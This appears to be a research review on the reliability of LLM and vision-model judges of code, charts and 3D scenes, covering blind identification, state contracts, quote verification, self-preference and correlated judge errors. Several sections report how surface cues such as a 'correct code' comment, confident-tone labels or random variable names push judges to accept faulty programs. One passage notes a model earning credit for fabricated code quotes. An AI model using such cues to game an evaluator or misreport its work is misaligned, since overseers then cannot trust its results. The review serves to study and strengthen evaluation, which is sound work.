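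| Judge | Relevant score fell | Average change in that score | Total score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65 of 71 | −2.36 points | 66 of 71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68 of 71 | −2.02 points | 71 of 71 |

Neither judge gave any damaged picture a higher total than the undamaged version. Both had the most trouble with geometry, where they failed to notice a shortened trapezoid side and a missing right-angle label. Qwen also did not notice that a chart bar was missing, which on the sales chart would mean losing a month's sales.

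These detection rates are encouraging, but they count any drop in score as a detected error. A picture that drops from 4.8 to 4.6 counts, even though a rule that accepts any score above 4 would still pass it. The average drops are too large for most cases to be like this. The bigger limitation is that a person with a new task rarely has a correct picture to show the judge.

Periasami and colleagues also cap the total score when there is a serious error, as Ye and colleagues do. If a chart has materially wrong numbers, its total can't exceed 2.5 out of 5, however neat the rest is. Removing all such caps lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.836 to 0.817 for Qwen and from 0.849 to 0.832 for Kimi. The cap on wrong numbers can only help when the judge detects the error.

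### Features that the judge expects to find

The wording of a question can lead a judge to a particular answer. An early version of Bakshi's judge was asked whether each picture showed the swamp. It said yes to all 30 pictures from three worlds, including one of a volcano that the navigator had saved as the swamp.

The replacement is blind identification. The evaluator retakes each saved picture with the page's buttons and labels hidden, because a highlighted legend entry could reveal the answer. It then shuffles a world's pictures into a single request and asks the model which region each one shows. A picture counts as a close view of the swamp only if the model identifies the swamp without a hint. Otherwise, the judge must rely on the wide views for that region.

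This protects the choice of region, but the later questions still name the item to look for. *VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) goes further with animated scenes by having the judge describe the video before it reads the task. An object or place earns full credit for being recognisable only if that description names the right kind of thing, and half credit if the judge recognises it only after reading the task.

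Models differ a lot in how easily they accept a false suggestion. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) scored eight models on their resistance to false claims about 250 scientific figures, with higher scores meaning more resistance. Gemini scored 0.91, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 and Phi-4 scored 0.21. Larger models did not always score higher. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.45, while one with 8 billion scored 0.57. Even without a false suggestion in the question, models can rely on their own expectations. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answered questions about charts from what they had learned in training instead of what the charts showed.

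The judges in SimuScene and *DEEPCHART* (2026) must answer "No" when the image is unclear. DEEPCHART's chart judge must also reply with one word and no reasoning. The rule about unclear images should reduce false acceptances, but it will also make judges reject correct charts with small labels.

A judge that expects defects can also report them in correct work. Bakshi had a model look for floating blocks, which are usually a fault in a world made of cubes. In Claude Fable 5.1's world, the model flagged the loose rocks under the island, the clouds and the volcanic ash, all of which the prompt asks for. The program had deliberately placed 70 separate cubes under the island. The same world passed when viewed from above, so the verdict depended on the camera angle. The obvious remedy is to give the model a list of the floating things the task requires.

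### State that no picture shows

If the task is to write a basketball game, a screenshot can show the hoop, the ball and a scoreboard, but not whether the ball falls at the right rate or whether the program adds a point when the ball goes through the hoop.

*WorldCoder-Bench* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) tests such programs with state contracts. A contract is a hidden list of the values a program should hold and how they should change after each action. The program must publish its values under names the task specifies, such as `ballPosition` and `score`. A script then presses keys, reads the values before and after, and compares the changes with the contract. The score is the weighted share of expected changes that occurred.

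The researchers compared these scores with the verdicts of three other judges on 1,434 programs from seven models. In the table, "low-scoring" means a contract score under 30%. Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 1 if two measures put the programs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Judge | All programs passed | Low-scoring programs passed | Rank correlation with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
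| Checks on page elements such as buttons | 32.6% | 33.7% | −0.021 |
| GPT-5.4 with screenshots | 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.068 |
| Agent that can use the page and read its code | 49.7% | 45.6% | 0.111 |

The agent was far too lenient by this standard. It passed 45.6% of the low-scoring programs and was little better than chance at telling them apart from the rest. It also cost roughly 200 times as much as running a contract, although experts have to write the contracts first.

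The screenshot judge rejected almost every program, passing only about 39 of the 1,434, so it rarely accepted a broken one. The correlations therefore don't show that screenshots lead judges to accept broken programs.

That strictness may even be about right. Of 410 programs by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models, only 17 (4%) passed every check in their contracts. If the same share held for all 1,434 programs, at most about 8% of the programs the agent passed would be fully correct. The screenshot judge's overall pass rate would then be about right, but the negative correlation suggests that it was passing the wrong programs.

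The contracts aren't a perfect reference, though. They read values by name, so a program that publishes `ball_pos` instead of `ballPosition` fails even if the game works on screen. Lu and colleagues looked at 596 programs that made none of the expected changes. In 42.8% of them, the main diagnosis was a wrong name or data type, and in another 40.8% it was controls that didn't affect the published values. Penalising a model for ignoring the names is fair because the task states them. But players never see those names, so some of the low-scoring programs that the agent passed may have been good games.

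All nine models tested on the benchmark scored zero on all nine "creative" tasks, which looks especially suspicious. The researchers attribute failures of this kind to incorrect logic in the programs, but 89% of the failed creative programs they diagnosed also had wrong names or types. Liu and colleagues audited faulty checks and found that when different models fail in the same way, the check is sometimes to blame, so these tasks deserve human review.

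The researchers tested the naming problem by adding the missing code to programs that hadn't published any values, 21 by Kimi-K2.5 and 15 by Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the models' average scores by 1.9 and 1.4 points, or about 19 points for each repaired program. That is close to what these models scored on the other tasks, so the programs weren't successes that the scoring had missed. The test doesn't cover programs that published their values under wrong names.

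Published values can also mislead in the other direction, because a program can report 100 particles without drawing any. Reading the state from the software that runs the program is safer where possible. Bakshi's evaluator gets the scene and the camera through a developer tool built into Three.js, the graphics library that all the worlds use, so the task description doesn't have to mention the grader. This works for objects and positions, but not for values the graphics library doesn't track, such as the score of a basketball game.

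### Checking a claim against the code

When a judge says a program contains cacti, an evaluator can ask the judge for the lines that build them and then search the file for those lines. Bakshi added this step after a model earned credit for a plausible line of palm-tree code that was not in the program.

The check searches the file for the quoted lines, ignoring spacing, and at least 80% of them must be there. The lines must come from the code for the right region, and one quote can't support two items. At first, the check also rejected real code that a model had shortened or joined onto one line, which lowered one test's score from 14 to 8. Now a model can repair a bad quote only by choosing line numbers, which a program uses to copy the lines from the file. This raised the score to 13.

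Simpler ways of searching the code worked badly. A keyword check gave full marks for region coverage to every genuine world and to a one-line file that only named things "pine" and "lava". Another check used 83 text patterns, and 43 of them matched only one model's file. Renaming variables, which changes nothing on the screen, moved its score by up to 14 points out of 38.

A matching quote proves that the code exists, but not that it runs or that the judge understood it. Bakshi also had a model read each program to work out which regions touch each other, and compared its answers with the actual maps of four worlds. The model was right on 61 of 76 pairs.

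The combined judge gives half of an item's points for a verified quote and half for a sighting in the pictures. To test it, Bakshi removed five features from a copy of Claude Fable 5.1's world and reran it on the affected regions. A perfect judge would give the removed features no points.

| Removed feature | How it was disabled | Original points | Code only | Wide pictures only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
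| Blizzard | Switched off inside the code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Meadow flowers | Code deleted | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cacti | Code kept but never called | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mangroves | Code kept but never called | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Palms | Code kept but never called | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Total | | 7.11 | 5.44 | 1.67 | 3.55 |

The code-only judge credited four of the five missing features because their code was still in the file. The combined judge credited the same four, but gave three of them half marks. It gave the blizzard full marks because the quoted code came from the switched-off line and the visual judge mistook drifting snow near the peaks for a blizzard. The judge that saw only wide pictures did best, crediting only the blizzard.

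So adding code to the pictures made the judge worse at noticing that something was gone. Code can provide evidence for features that the pictures miss, but this test couldn't show that benefit because it contains only features that should fail. Requiring both kinds of evidence, instead of giving half credit for either, would have rejected every removed feature except the blizzard. But across the five worlds, it would also have rejected all 105 items that had code but were not seen in the pictures, including any that were just out of view.

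It is better to investigate such an item further. Bakshi proposes checking whether the quoted code can be reached when the world runs. Browsers can already record which lines of a page's code ran, and this record would show that nothing called the cactus code and that the blizzard line never ran. If the code did run, the navigator could take another look.

This experiment shows how each kind of judge can fail, but it can't give reliable error rates. It covers only five features in one world, and verdicts on 7 of the 32 unchanged items switched in the same rerun. A sixth removal, of volcanic ash, was left out because the volcano still threw up other material that satisfied the requirement.

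### Rules for the facts, pictures for what a viewer can see

Chen and colleagues divide the checking more sharply between rules and a visual judge. In their benchmark, coding agents write Blender programs that produce plain grey videos, which a video generator can later turn into realistic footage. The 242 tasks specify people, movements, camera angles and cuts. An evaluator runs each program again and reads the position of every person, object and camera in every frame. Rules compare these positions with the facts the task requires, with a median of 408 checks per task. Gemini 4 then judges the video at two frames per second, but only on things that passed the rules.

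Two examples show why it helps to use both rules and a visual judge. One task asked for riders turning at eye level, and a weak agent filmed them from high above. The rules caught this, while the visual judge gave the video 95.5 out of 100. The judge's instructions leave camera placement to the rules, so this miss is less serious than it seems. In the other example, a car passed the rules because it was in the frame and turning, but the visual judge caught that it was a tiny dot no viewer could identify.

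Events such as a person standing up or picking something up depend most on both checks. Across all the agents, 36% of the required events passed the rules and were clear to the visual judge. Another 31% passed the rules, but the judge rated them only partly clear (17%) or not visible as described (14%). The rest failed the rules. Using the rules alone would have nearly doubled the number of events counted as successful.

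Nobody checked these individual verdicts against human labels. For each task, people did choose which of two videos was easier to understand, and their choices ranked the agents much as the visual judge did (a correlation of 0.92). For single videos, two other models' scores correlated with Gemini 4's at only 0.73 and 0.76. Those two models averaged about 61 points and Gemini 4 averaged 75, so a pass mark chosen for one of these judges would be wrong for another.

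The researchers planted defects in 12 good programs, which tested the rules but not the visual judge. Delaying all the action by four seconds lowered the score by 9.8 points, and removing everyone except one person lowered it by 12.1. Lifting people a metre off the ground lowered it by only 0.8. The visual judge wouldn't reliably catch this either, because it is told that the rules already cover physical plausibility. Before relying on the rules to check a requirement, it is worth planting a violation to make sure they detect it.

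Rules that are too strict create a similar risk. They miss some changes of posture, such as falls, and the visual judge can't correct these errors because the evaluator doesn't send it failed items. Having a person review a sample of the failures would show how often this happens.

The agents looked at pictures of their work while writing their scripts, and in 1,377 of 2,582 runs they said that the result matched the task or looked right. Those runs had almost as many errors in camera angle, camera movement and events as the other runs. A general statement that a picture "looks right" is therefore weak evidence that any single requirement was met, and it does not replace specific questions about each requirement.

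### Wrong numbers in a convincing chart

A visual judge that reads a chart accurately can still miss the script with the wrong sums. If the script draws a January bar of 90,000 instead of 50,000, the judge might read the bar's height correctly and still accept the chart.

Wu and colleagues' test of chart judges includes charts with wrong data, but the judges could compare each chart with the original, and their explanations depend on that comparison. One explanation is that a line has six data points instead of five, and another is that the bars for morning traffic differ in height from those in the original. In a third example, Gemini 3 Pro is credited with detecting that a whole data series is missing. Without the original, each of these charts could look normal.

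Visual judges can also misread a chart's values. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet with questions about charts, including some that were partly damaged or covered. Accuracy fell considerably on those charts, and the models sometimes invented values or misread trends. *Vibe Visualizing* also cites evidence that truncated or inverted axes make models less reliable, so a judge may misread a bar chart whose axis starts at 40,000 instead of zero.

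Giving the judge the twelve correct totals would help it catch the wrong sums, since the difference between 50,000 and 90,000 is easy to see. It wouldn't help much if the script had dropped a single order worth 500, which would change the height of a 300-pixel bar by only three pixels.

It would be more reliable to compare the numbers before the chart is saved as an image. Periasami and colleagues' evaluator replaces Matplotlib's save function with one that controls where each script's picture goes and how large it is. A replacement function could also read the height of every bar before saving the chart, and a program could compare the heights with totals calculated from sales.csv. This wouldn't require the user to ask for anything extra or the script to print its totals.

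This check would find a January bar of 90,000 where there should be 50,000, and no bars in the blank image. The odd but correct script would pass, because the check doesn't depend on how the script calculated its totals. The check would need to allow for horizontal bars, which store their values as widths, and for scripts that may reasonably plot sales in thousands. Scripts that use another plotting library would need a different version of the check. Once the numbers match, the visual judge can concentrate on whether the labels are readable and whether the legend covers the December bar.

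## Choosing the judge: self-preference, surface features and shared errors

The choice of model also matters, because good evidence helps little if the judge can't reason about it. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems and asked which answer in each pair was correct. The answers are complete programs in 2,103 pairs, repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and test cases in 840. Both answers in a pair come from the same model.

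Most of the judges had to write their own solution before choosing, and ties weren't allowed. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows how often six of the judges chose correctly.

| Judge | Kind of model | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
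| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, small | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Non-reasoning, trained to judge | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Non-reasoning, trained to judge | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better than the others. Qwen3-8B, with about a ninth as many parameters as the two 70B judges, beat both by more than nine points on average. These models are now all at least a generation old, so the table is a poor guide to which model to pick today, but the advantage of reasoning is large enough that it probably still holds.

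Special training as a judge didn't help. Jiang and colleagues tested two judges called RM-R1 and the general reasoning models they were built from. The larger judge averaged 62.6%, compared with 67.7% for its base model, and the smaller one averaged 63.1%, compared with 64.7%. The researchers suggest that training sets for judges contain too little code and too many general human preferences.

Choosing between two programs is also easier than deciding whether one program works. When ten of the models scored each program separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 45.5% of pairs and the faulty one the higher score in 7.6%, so it was usually right when its scores differed, but it tied the other 46.9%. A pairwise accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't measure how often the judge would wrongly accept or reject a single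 script.

### Comments, variable names and unused code

A judge should give the same verdict on two programs that behave identically. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in the later version of their benchmark paper that changed variable names and misleading comments affect all their judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in detail.

They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the original comments and then made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict and saw one program at a time, so the results directly give false acceptance and false rejection rates. These are the rates for two of the judges on the Python programs.

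| Change to the program | GPT-4o: false acceptance | GPT-4o: false rejection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false acceptance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% | 19.3% | 35.8% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| A comment that an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 36.8% |
| A comment that a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 20.4% | 13.2% | 46.8% |
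| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% | 14.5% | 51.3% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| One function that nothing calls | 32.8% | 22.3% | 19.8% | 39.3% |

The two-word comment had one of the largest effects. It made GPT-4o accept almost half of the faulty programs and raised Claude's false acceptance rate by 15 points. Llama 3.1 70B was even more susceptible: it accepted 83.3% of the correct Python programs with the comment and 49.0% without it. Comments that described the wrong task made the judges reject many correct programs. Each effect was similar in size across all five languages.

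These changes mostly make a judge more lenient or stricter towards all programs, without making it much worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. With the "correct code" comment, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%. Claude's rose from 72.5% to 74.1%, because it had been too strict before. In practice, though, only some scripts will carry such a comment. If a model often adds comments saying its code is correct, the judge will pass its failing scripts more often than those of a model that doesn't.

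The effect of variable names is harder to explain. Random names make code more difficult for people to read, yet they made most of the judges more likely to accept it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of two random letters were enough, and longer names had a stronger effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may take long names as a sign of sophistication, but they didn't test this.

Adding one unused function shifted verdicts in no consistent direction, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate from 36.5% to 53.4% and lowered its false rejection rate from 20.3% to 10.7%. The eight functions also made the programs five to six times as long, so length alone may have caused the change.

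Moon and colleagues then told Gemini to write test cases before judging. This halved the average effect of the six changes on faulty programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but reduced the effect on correct programs only from 5.2 to 4.2. The comment "correct code" still raised the judge's acceptance rate by 8.1 points for correct programs and 6.7 points for faulty ones. These reductions were not worth the loss of accuracy on unchanged programs, which fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

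Removing comments before judging is simpler. It also removes useful explanations, but these seem to help the judge little. When Jiang and colleagues took the comments out of the programs in their pairs, the average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. For a script from an unknown source, it is worth losing one point of accuracy to remove such an easy way to influence the judge. The script that runs should still be the original, in case removing the comments damages it.

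Current models are probably less susceptible to surface features than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the physics programs with 93% accuracy, even though some had altered variable names or comments from unrelated programs. It could not have been that accurate if such changes often reversed its verdicts. The programs contained no direct claims of correctness, though, so this result doesn't show whether such claims would mislead it.

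### The order of two answers and the labels on them

Judges that compare two scripts can also favour one because of its position. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, changing the position of the correct answer changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct program came first, but when it judged repairs, it was more accurate when the correct one came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed least.

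*Bias in the Loop* used the same pairs to test the effect of notes about the answers. The code stayed the same, but the prompt described the first answer as, for example, a refined version or the work of a well-known model. The paper reports accuracy separately for pairs with the correct answer first and second. For pairs of programs, the table uses these accuracies to show how often each judge chose the first answer. This share is the average of the judge's accuracy when the correct answer came first and its error rate when the correct answer came second. A perfect judge would choose the first answer 50% of the time.

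| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 46% | 58% |
| Has a confident tone, while the other is hesitant | 55% | 92% |
| Is a refined version of the other | 56% | 85% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 50% | 77% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 47% | 64% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 47% | 59% |
| Is long and detailed, while the other is concise | 39% | 29% |

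Qwen2.5-Coder-3B almost always chose the answer with the confident tone. When that answer was wrong, the judge chose correctly only 8.4% of the time. Without any notes, it was right in about 53% of comparisons, barely better than guessing, so it had little besides tone to base its choice on. Qwen3-4B was right in 71% and followed the notes much less.

Both are very small models, and one general Qwen configuration gave a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases. The percentages for Qwen3-4B may therefore come from an unrepresentative part of the benchmark.

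*Bias in the Loop* also includes results for a GPT model, but they look unreliable. For all 11 notes on all three tasks, the change in GPT's overall accuracy equals the change in Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. For instance, a confident tone raises both by 8.88 points on pairs of programs. Separate experiments would almost never match in all 33 cases, so the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence unless somebody can explain the match.

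Showing each pair in both orders exposes a preference for a position, but it doubles the number of judge calls. If the verdict changes with the order, the judge does not reliably prefer either script. Swapping the order doesn't expose the effect of labels, because they move with the scripts, so an evaluator should remove model names, claims of quality and any revision history before the judge sees the scripts. Judging one script at a time avoids the order problem, but comments and labels can still affect the verdict.

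### Developers and judges weigh code differently

Developers' real requests are vaguer than contest problems, which specify exactly what a program must do. Judges do worse at predicting which of two answers a developer will choose than at judging contest solutions. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 such choices in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing a selected passage, and answering a programming question in a chat. They tested 13 judges and counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

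| Setting | Best judge | Matches the developer, when consistent | Share of pairs with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 82% |
| Editing | Skywork-Critic-70B | 56% | 57% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracy figures that Mittal and colleagues publish for each judge. It shows that Atla Selene 1 gave no usable verdict on almost two-thirds of the pairs, which makes its chat result much less impressive. GPT-5 mini matched the developer nearly as often (66%) and was consistent on 88% of the pairs.

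A perfect score isn't realistic, since people disagree about these choices too. On 30 examples in each setting, the annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. These percentages are rough because there were so few examples.

To find out what the judges valued, the researchers had a language model list the differences between answers, such as more error handling or clearer names. A model then scored every pair on each item, and a statistical model estimated how much weight people and judges gave it. Their weights differed significantly on eight items. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while people favoured shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem. For completions, judges put more weight on logic and less on clarity than people did.

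Some of these differences matter little when the question is whether a script worked. Giving logic more weight than clarity suits that question, even if a developer would have chosen a different script. The preference for long explanations is more worrying, because a script can be wrong even when its explanation is thorough.

### When a judge seems to favour its own work

A developer who uses the same model to write a script and to judge it risks self-preference, the model's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality justifies. The usual raw measure is how often a judge chooses its own answer over another model's. This measure is misleading because the judge's answer may be better. A strong model that chooses its own answer over a weak model's 90% of the time may be right every time.

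Crupi and colleagues make a fairer comparison by using test results to calculate a bias coefficient for each pair of judge and code author. The coefficient is the judge's average verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the average test outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). It is positive when the judge accepts more functions than pass the tests.

The coefficient can be zero even if every verdict is wrong. In Crupi and colleagues' example, a judge rejects five functions that pass the tests and accepts five that fail. The pass rate and the judge's acceptance rate are both 0.5, so the coefficient is zero.

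With base rate w, false acceptance rate f and false rejection rate r, the coefficient equals (1 − w)f − wr, so the two kinds of error offset each other and the result changes with the base rate. Every human-written function in the experiment had passed its tests, so w was 1 and the coefficient could only be zero or negative. The gap between GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 for human Java code and its positive coefficients for models' code therefore partly reflects the choice of functions.

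GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was 0.41 for its own Java functions and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 for other models' functions. The other four judges that Crupi and colleagues considered reliable enough to analyse showed no such preference. Their average coefficient for GPT-4-turbo's functions was 0.29, so GPT-4-turbo rated its own code more favourably than they did. A statistical test found a significant difference between GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on its own code and on other models' code, but the effect size was negligible. The test compared only the verdicts, so real differences in code quality could also have influenced the result.

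### Separating favouritism from difficulty

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a right one may be repeating an error rather than favouring its own work. If a model misreads a task and writes a faulty script, it may misread the task again when judging the script, and so accept it. It might have accepted the same mistake in a script from any other model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to separate these explanations. It works as follows.

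1. Find a problem on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer. For code, this means that the judge's program fails its tests and the reference program passes.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over many problems.

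Self-preference is the difference between how a judge rates its own wrong answers and how it rates other models' wrong answers. A judge that gives both a 40% chance of being correct is a bad judge of those problems, but it isn't favouring itself.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 51% of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

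The code results came from MBPP+, a version of the MBPP problems. Across 11 judges, the average vote for the judge's own wrong program was 32.7%, which was 4.4 points higher than for other models' wrong programs. These are the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong program | Vote for another model's wrong program | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 points |
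| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 points |

Qwen2.5-3B has the highest raw figure but was apparently guessing. The largest real preference for its own programs belongs to Qwen2.5-72B, which has one of the lowest raw figures. Seven of the 11 judges still showed significant self-preference on executable code, though it is much smaller than the raw measure suggests. Each code result rests on only 45 to 147 problems, so a small preference could easily go undetected.

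*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a different correction and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Its DBG score is how often a judge chose its own answer minus how often a panel of three other models chose that answer. The tests used chat answers, translations and factual questions, not code. Most judges had positive scores, and the scores were much higher for smaller models. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 points, while the version with 14 billion scored 2.1.

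However, the DBG score doesn't distinguish between favouritism and guessing. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and the model picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers half the time and score 42 points. This is probably what happened with the smallest Qwen model. The bias disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues tested the model on the same chat dataset, where it gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers about 50%.

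More of the bias remains for larger models after accounting for the baseline. On the same dataset, the excess was 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. These figures cover only cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. A DBG score covers all cases, and it falls when the judge fails to recognise that its own answer is better. A large model can therefore have a small DBG score and still favour its own answers when they are worse.

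The baseline is also imperfect because it matches answers by outcome, and two wrong programs aren't necessarily equally convincing. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4's excess was −22.8 points. GPT-4 may be biased against its own summaries, or the replacements may have been better. To check whether such differences affected their results, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and separately only models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

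Another weakness is that a replacement may come from the judge's own model family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, comparing its answers with those of another Qwen model hides the preference. An evaluator worried about this kind of preference should take the replacements from unrelated models.

Telling a judge that an answer came from its own family seems to have little effect. *Bias in the Loop* added a note saying so, which changed how often the two Qwen judges chose the first answer by −3.7 to +1.5 points, depending on the task. If self-preference is real, these judges would have to be responding to something in the code. *Beyond the Surface* reduced self-preference by rewriting both models' answers in the same style, for example from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that style explains part of it.

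The same method works for judging one script at a time. An evaluator collects tasks on which both the judge's model and an unrelated model wrote failing scripts, then compares the judge's false acceptance rates for the two models' scripts. For charts and other rendered results, the judge would see the pictures instead of the code. A picture hides most of a script's coding style, but models may also have recognisable habits in colours and layout, so the result for code may not hold for pictures.

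### When two judges make the same mistake

A second judge helps only if it catches failing scripts that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of failing scripts, and a script passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 1% of failing scripts get through. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure rises to 5.5%. If they always make the same errors, it is 10%, the same as with one judge.

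Larger panels have the same problem. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

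*CodeJudgeBench* offers evidence that judges' errors overlap a great deal. Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many of the best judges chose correctly. Judges with much lower scores almost certainly played no part in the sorting, so they would do equally well in all three groups if their errors were unrelated to those of the best judges.

| Judge, on pairs of programs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
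|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% |
| Prometheus-14B | 75.7% | 61.6% | 43.4% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 72.1% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3% | 56.5% | 43.4% |

The judges' accuracy falls steeply, to below 50% on the hard pairs, even though the models come from several companies. If the pairs were only difficult, the judges would be guessing and would score about 50%. Scores of 43% or 44% mean that something about the wrong program leads different judges to prefer it, so a majority vote among them would tend to lower accuracy on these pairs further.

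One judge, AceCodeRM-7B, did fail on different pairs from the others. This small model, which gives each program a score, chose the correct repair in 37% of easy pairs, 46% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones. But a second judge needs to be accurate as well as make different errors, and AceCodeRM-7B's overall accuracy on repairs was 46%, worse than guessing.

Surface features can also cause shared errors. Without any notes, Qwen3-4B slightly favoured the second answer and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured the first, so their position preferences would partly cancel out in a panel. But both judges favoured an answer more when it had a confident tone or the label "refined", and less when a label said it was long. Moon and colleagues tested judges from four companies, and all became more lenient when the code included the comment "correct code". A panel of these models would keep most of the error caused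 by such features.

A judge may share the most errors with the model that wrote the script, even if it doesn't favour that model. Five of Jiang and colleagues' judges had also written some of the programs, and the paper reports results separately by author for three of those judges. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's accuracy was above or below the average of 12 judges on the same programs.

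| Judge | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +10.7 | +13.5 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.0 | +0.3 | +6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.8 | −3.2 | −6.1 |

Each of the three judges had its weakest relative result on its own programs. Self-preference can't explain this, because the same model wrote both programs in every pair. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging one. The evidence is limited, since there are only three judges, and for the two Gemini models the gap between the weakest and next-weakest results is less than a point. Still, it is another reason to prefer a judge from a different family, provided that judge is about as capable.

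Capability should still take priority over avoiding self-preference. On MBPP+, the largest excess vote any judge gave its own wrong programs was about 10 points. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than 20 points more accurate than the non-reasoning judges. Replacing a strong judge with a much weaker one from another company just to avoid self-preference would probably cause more errors than it prevents.

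To choose a second judge, an evaluator can run both candidates on scripts with known labels and count the failing scripts that both accept. It is best to count shared false rejections separately, because a single correlation would mix the two kinds of error. For example, two strict judges may both reject the odd but correct sales script and still accept different failing scripts.

Changing the evidence the judge sees may help more than changing the model. Two different vision-language models that see only the sales chart will probably both accept the script with the wrong sums. A second copy of the first model could catch the error if it also had the correct monthly totals.

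## Measuring a judge and correcting the pass rate it reports

Jin and Chen found that changing only the prompt can greatly alter a judge's error rates, so published rates are a poor guide to a new judge. Anyone relying on a judge's verdicts therefore has to measure its error rates on the kind of scripts it will judge. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the evidence and the verdict rule. A later change to any of them means measuring again.
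2. Draw scripts at random from those the judge will assess, and have people label them without seeing its verdicts.
3. If too few of these scripts fail, add failing ones in a way that keeps the odds of selection known.
4. Plant defects in some working scripts, and count these results separately.
5. Run the judge several times on some of the same scripts.
6. Report both error rates, each with an interval, and the share of scripts that got no usable verdict.

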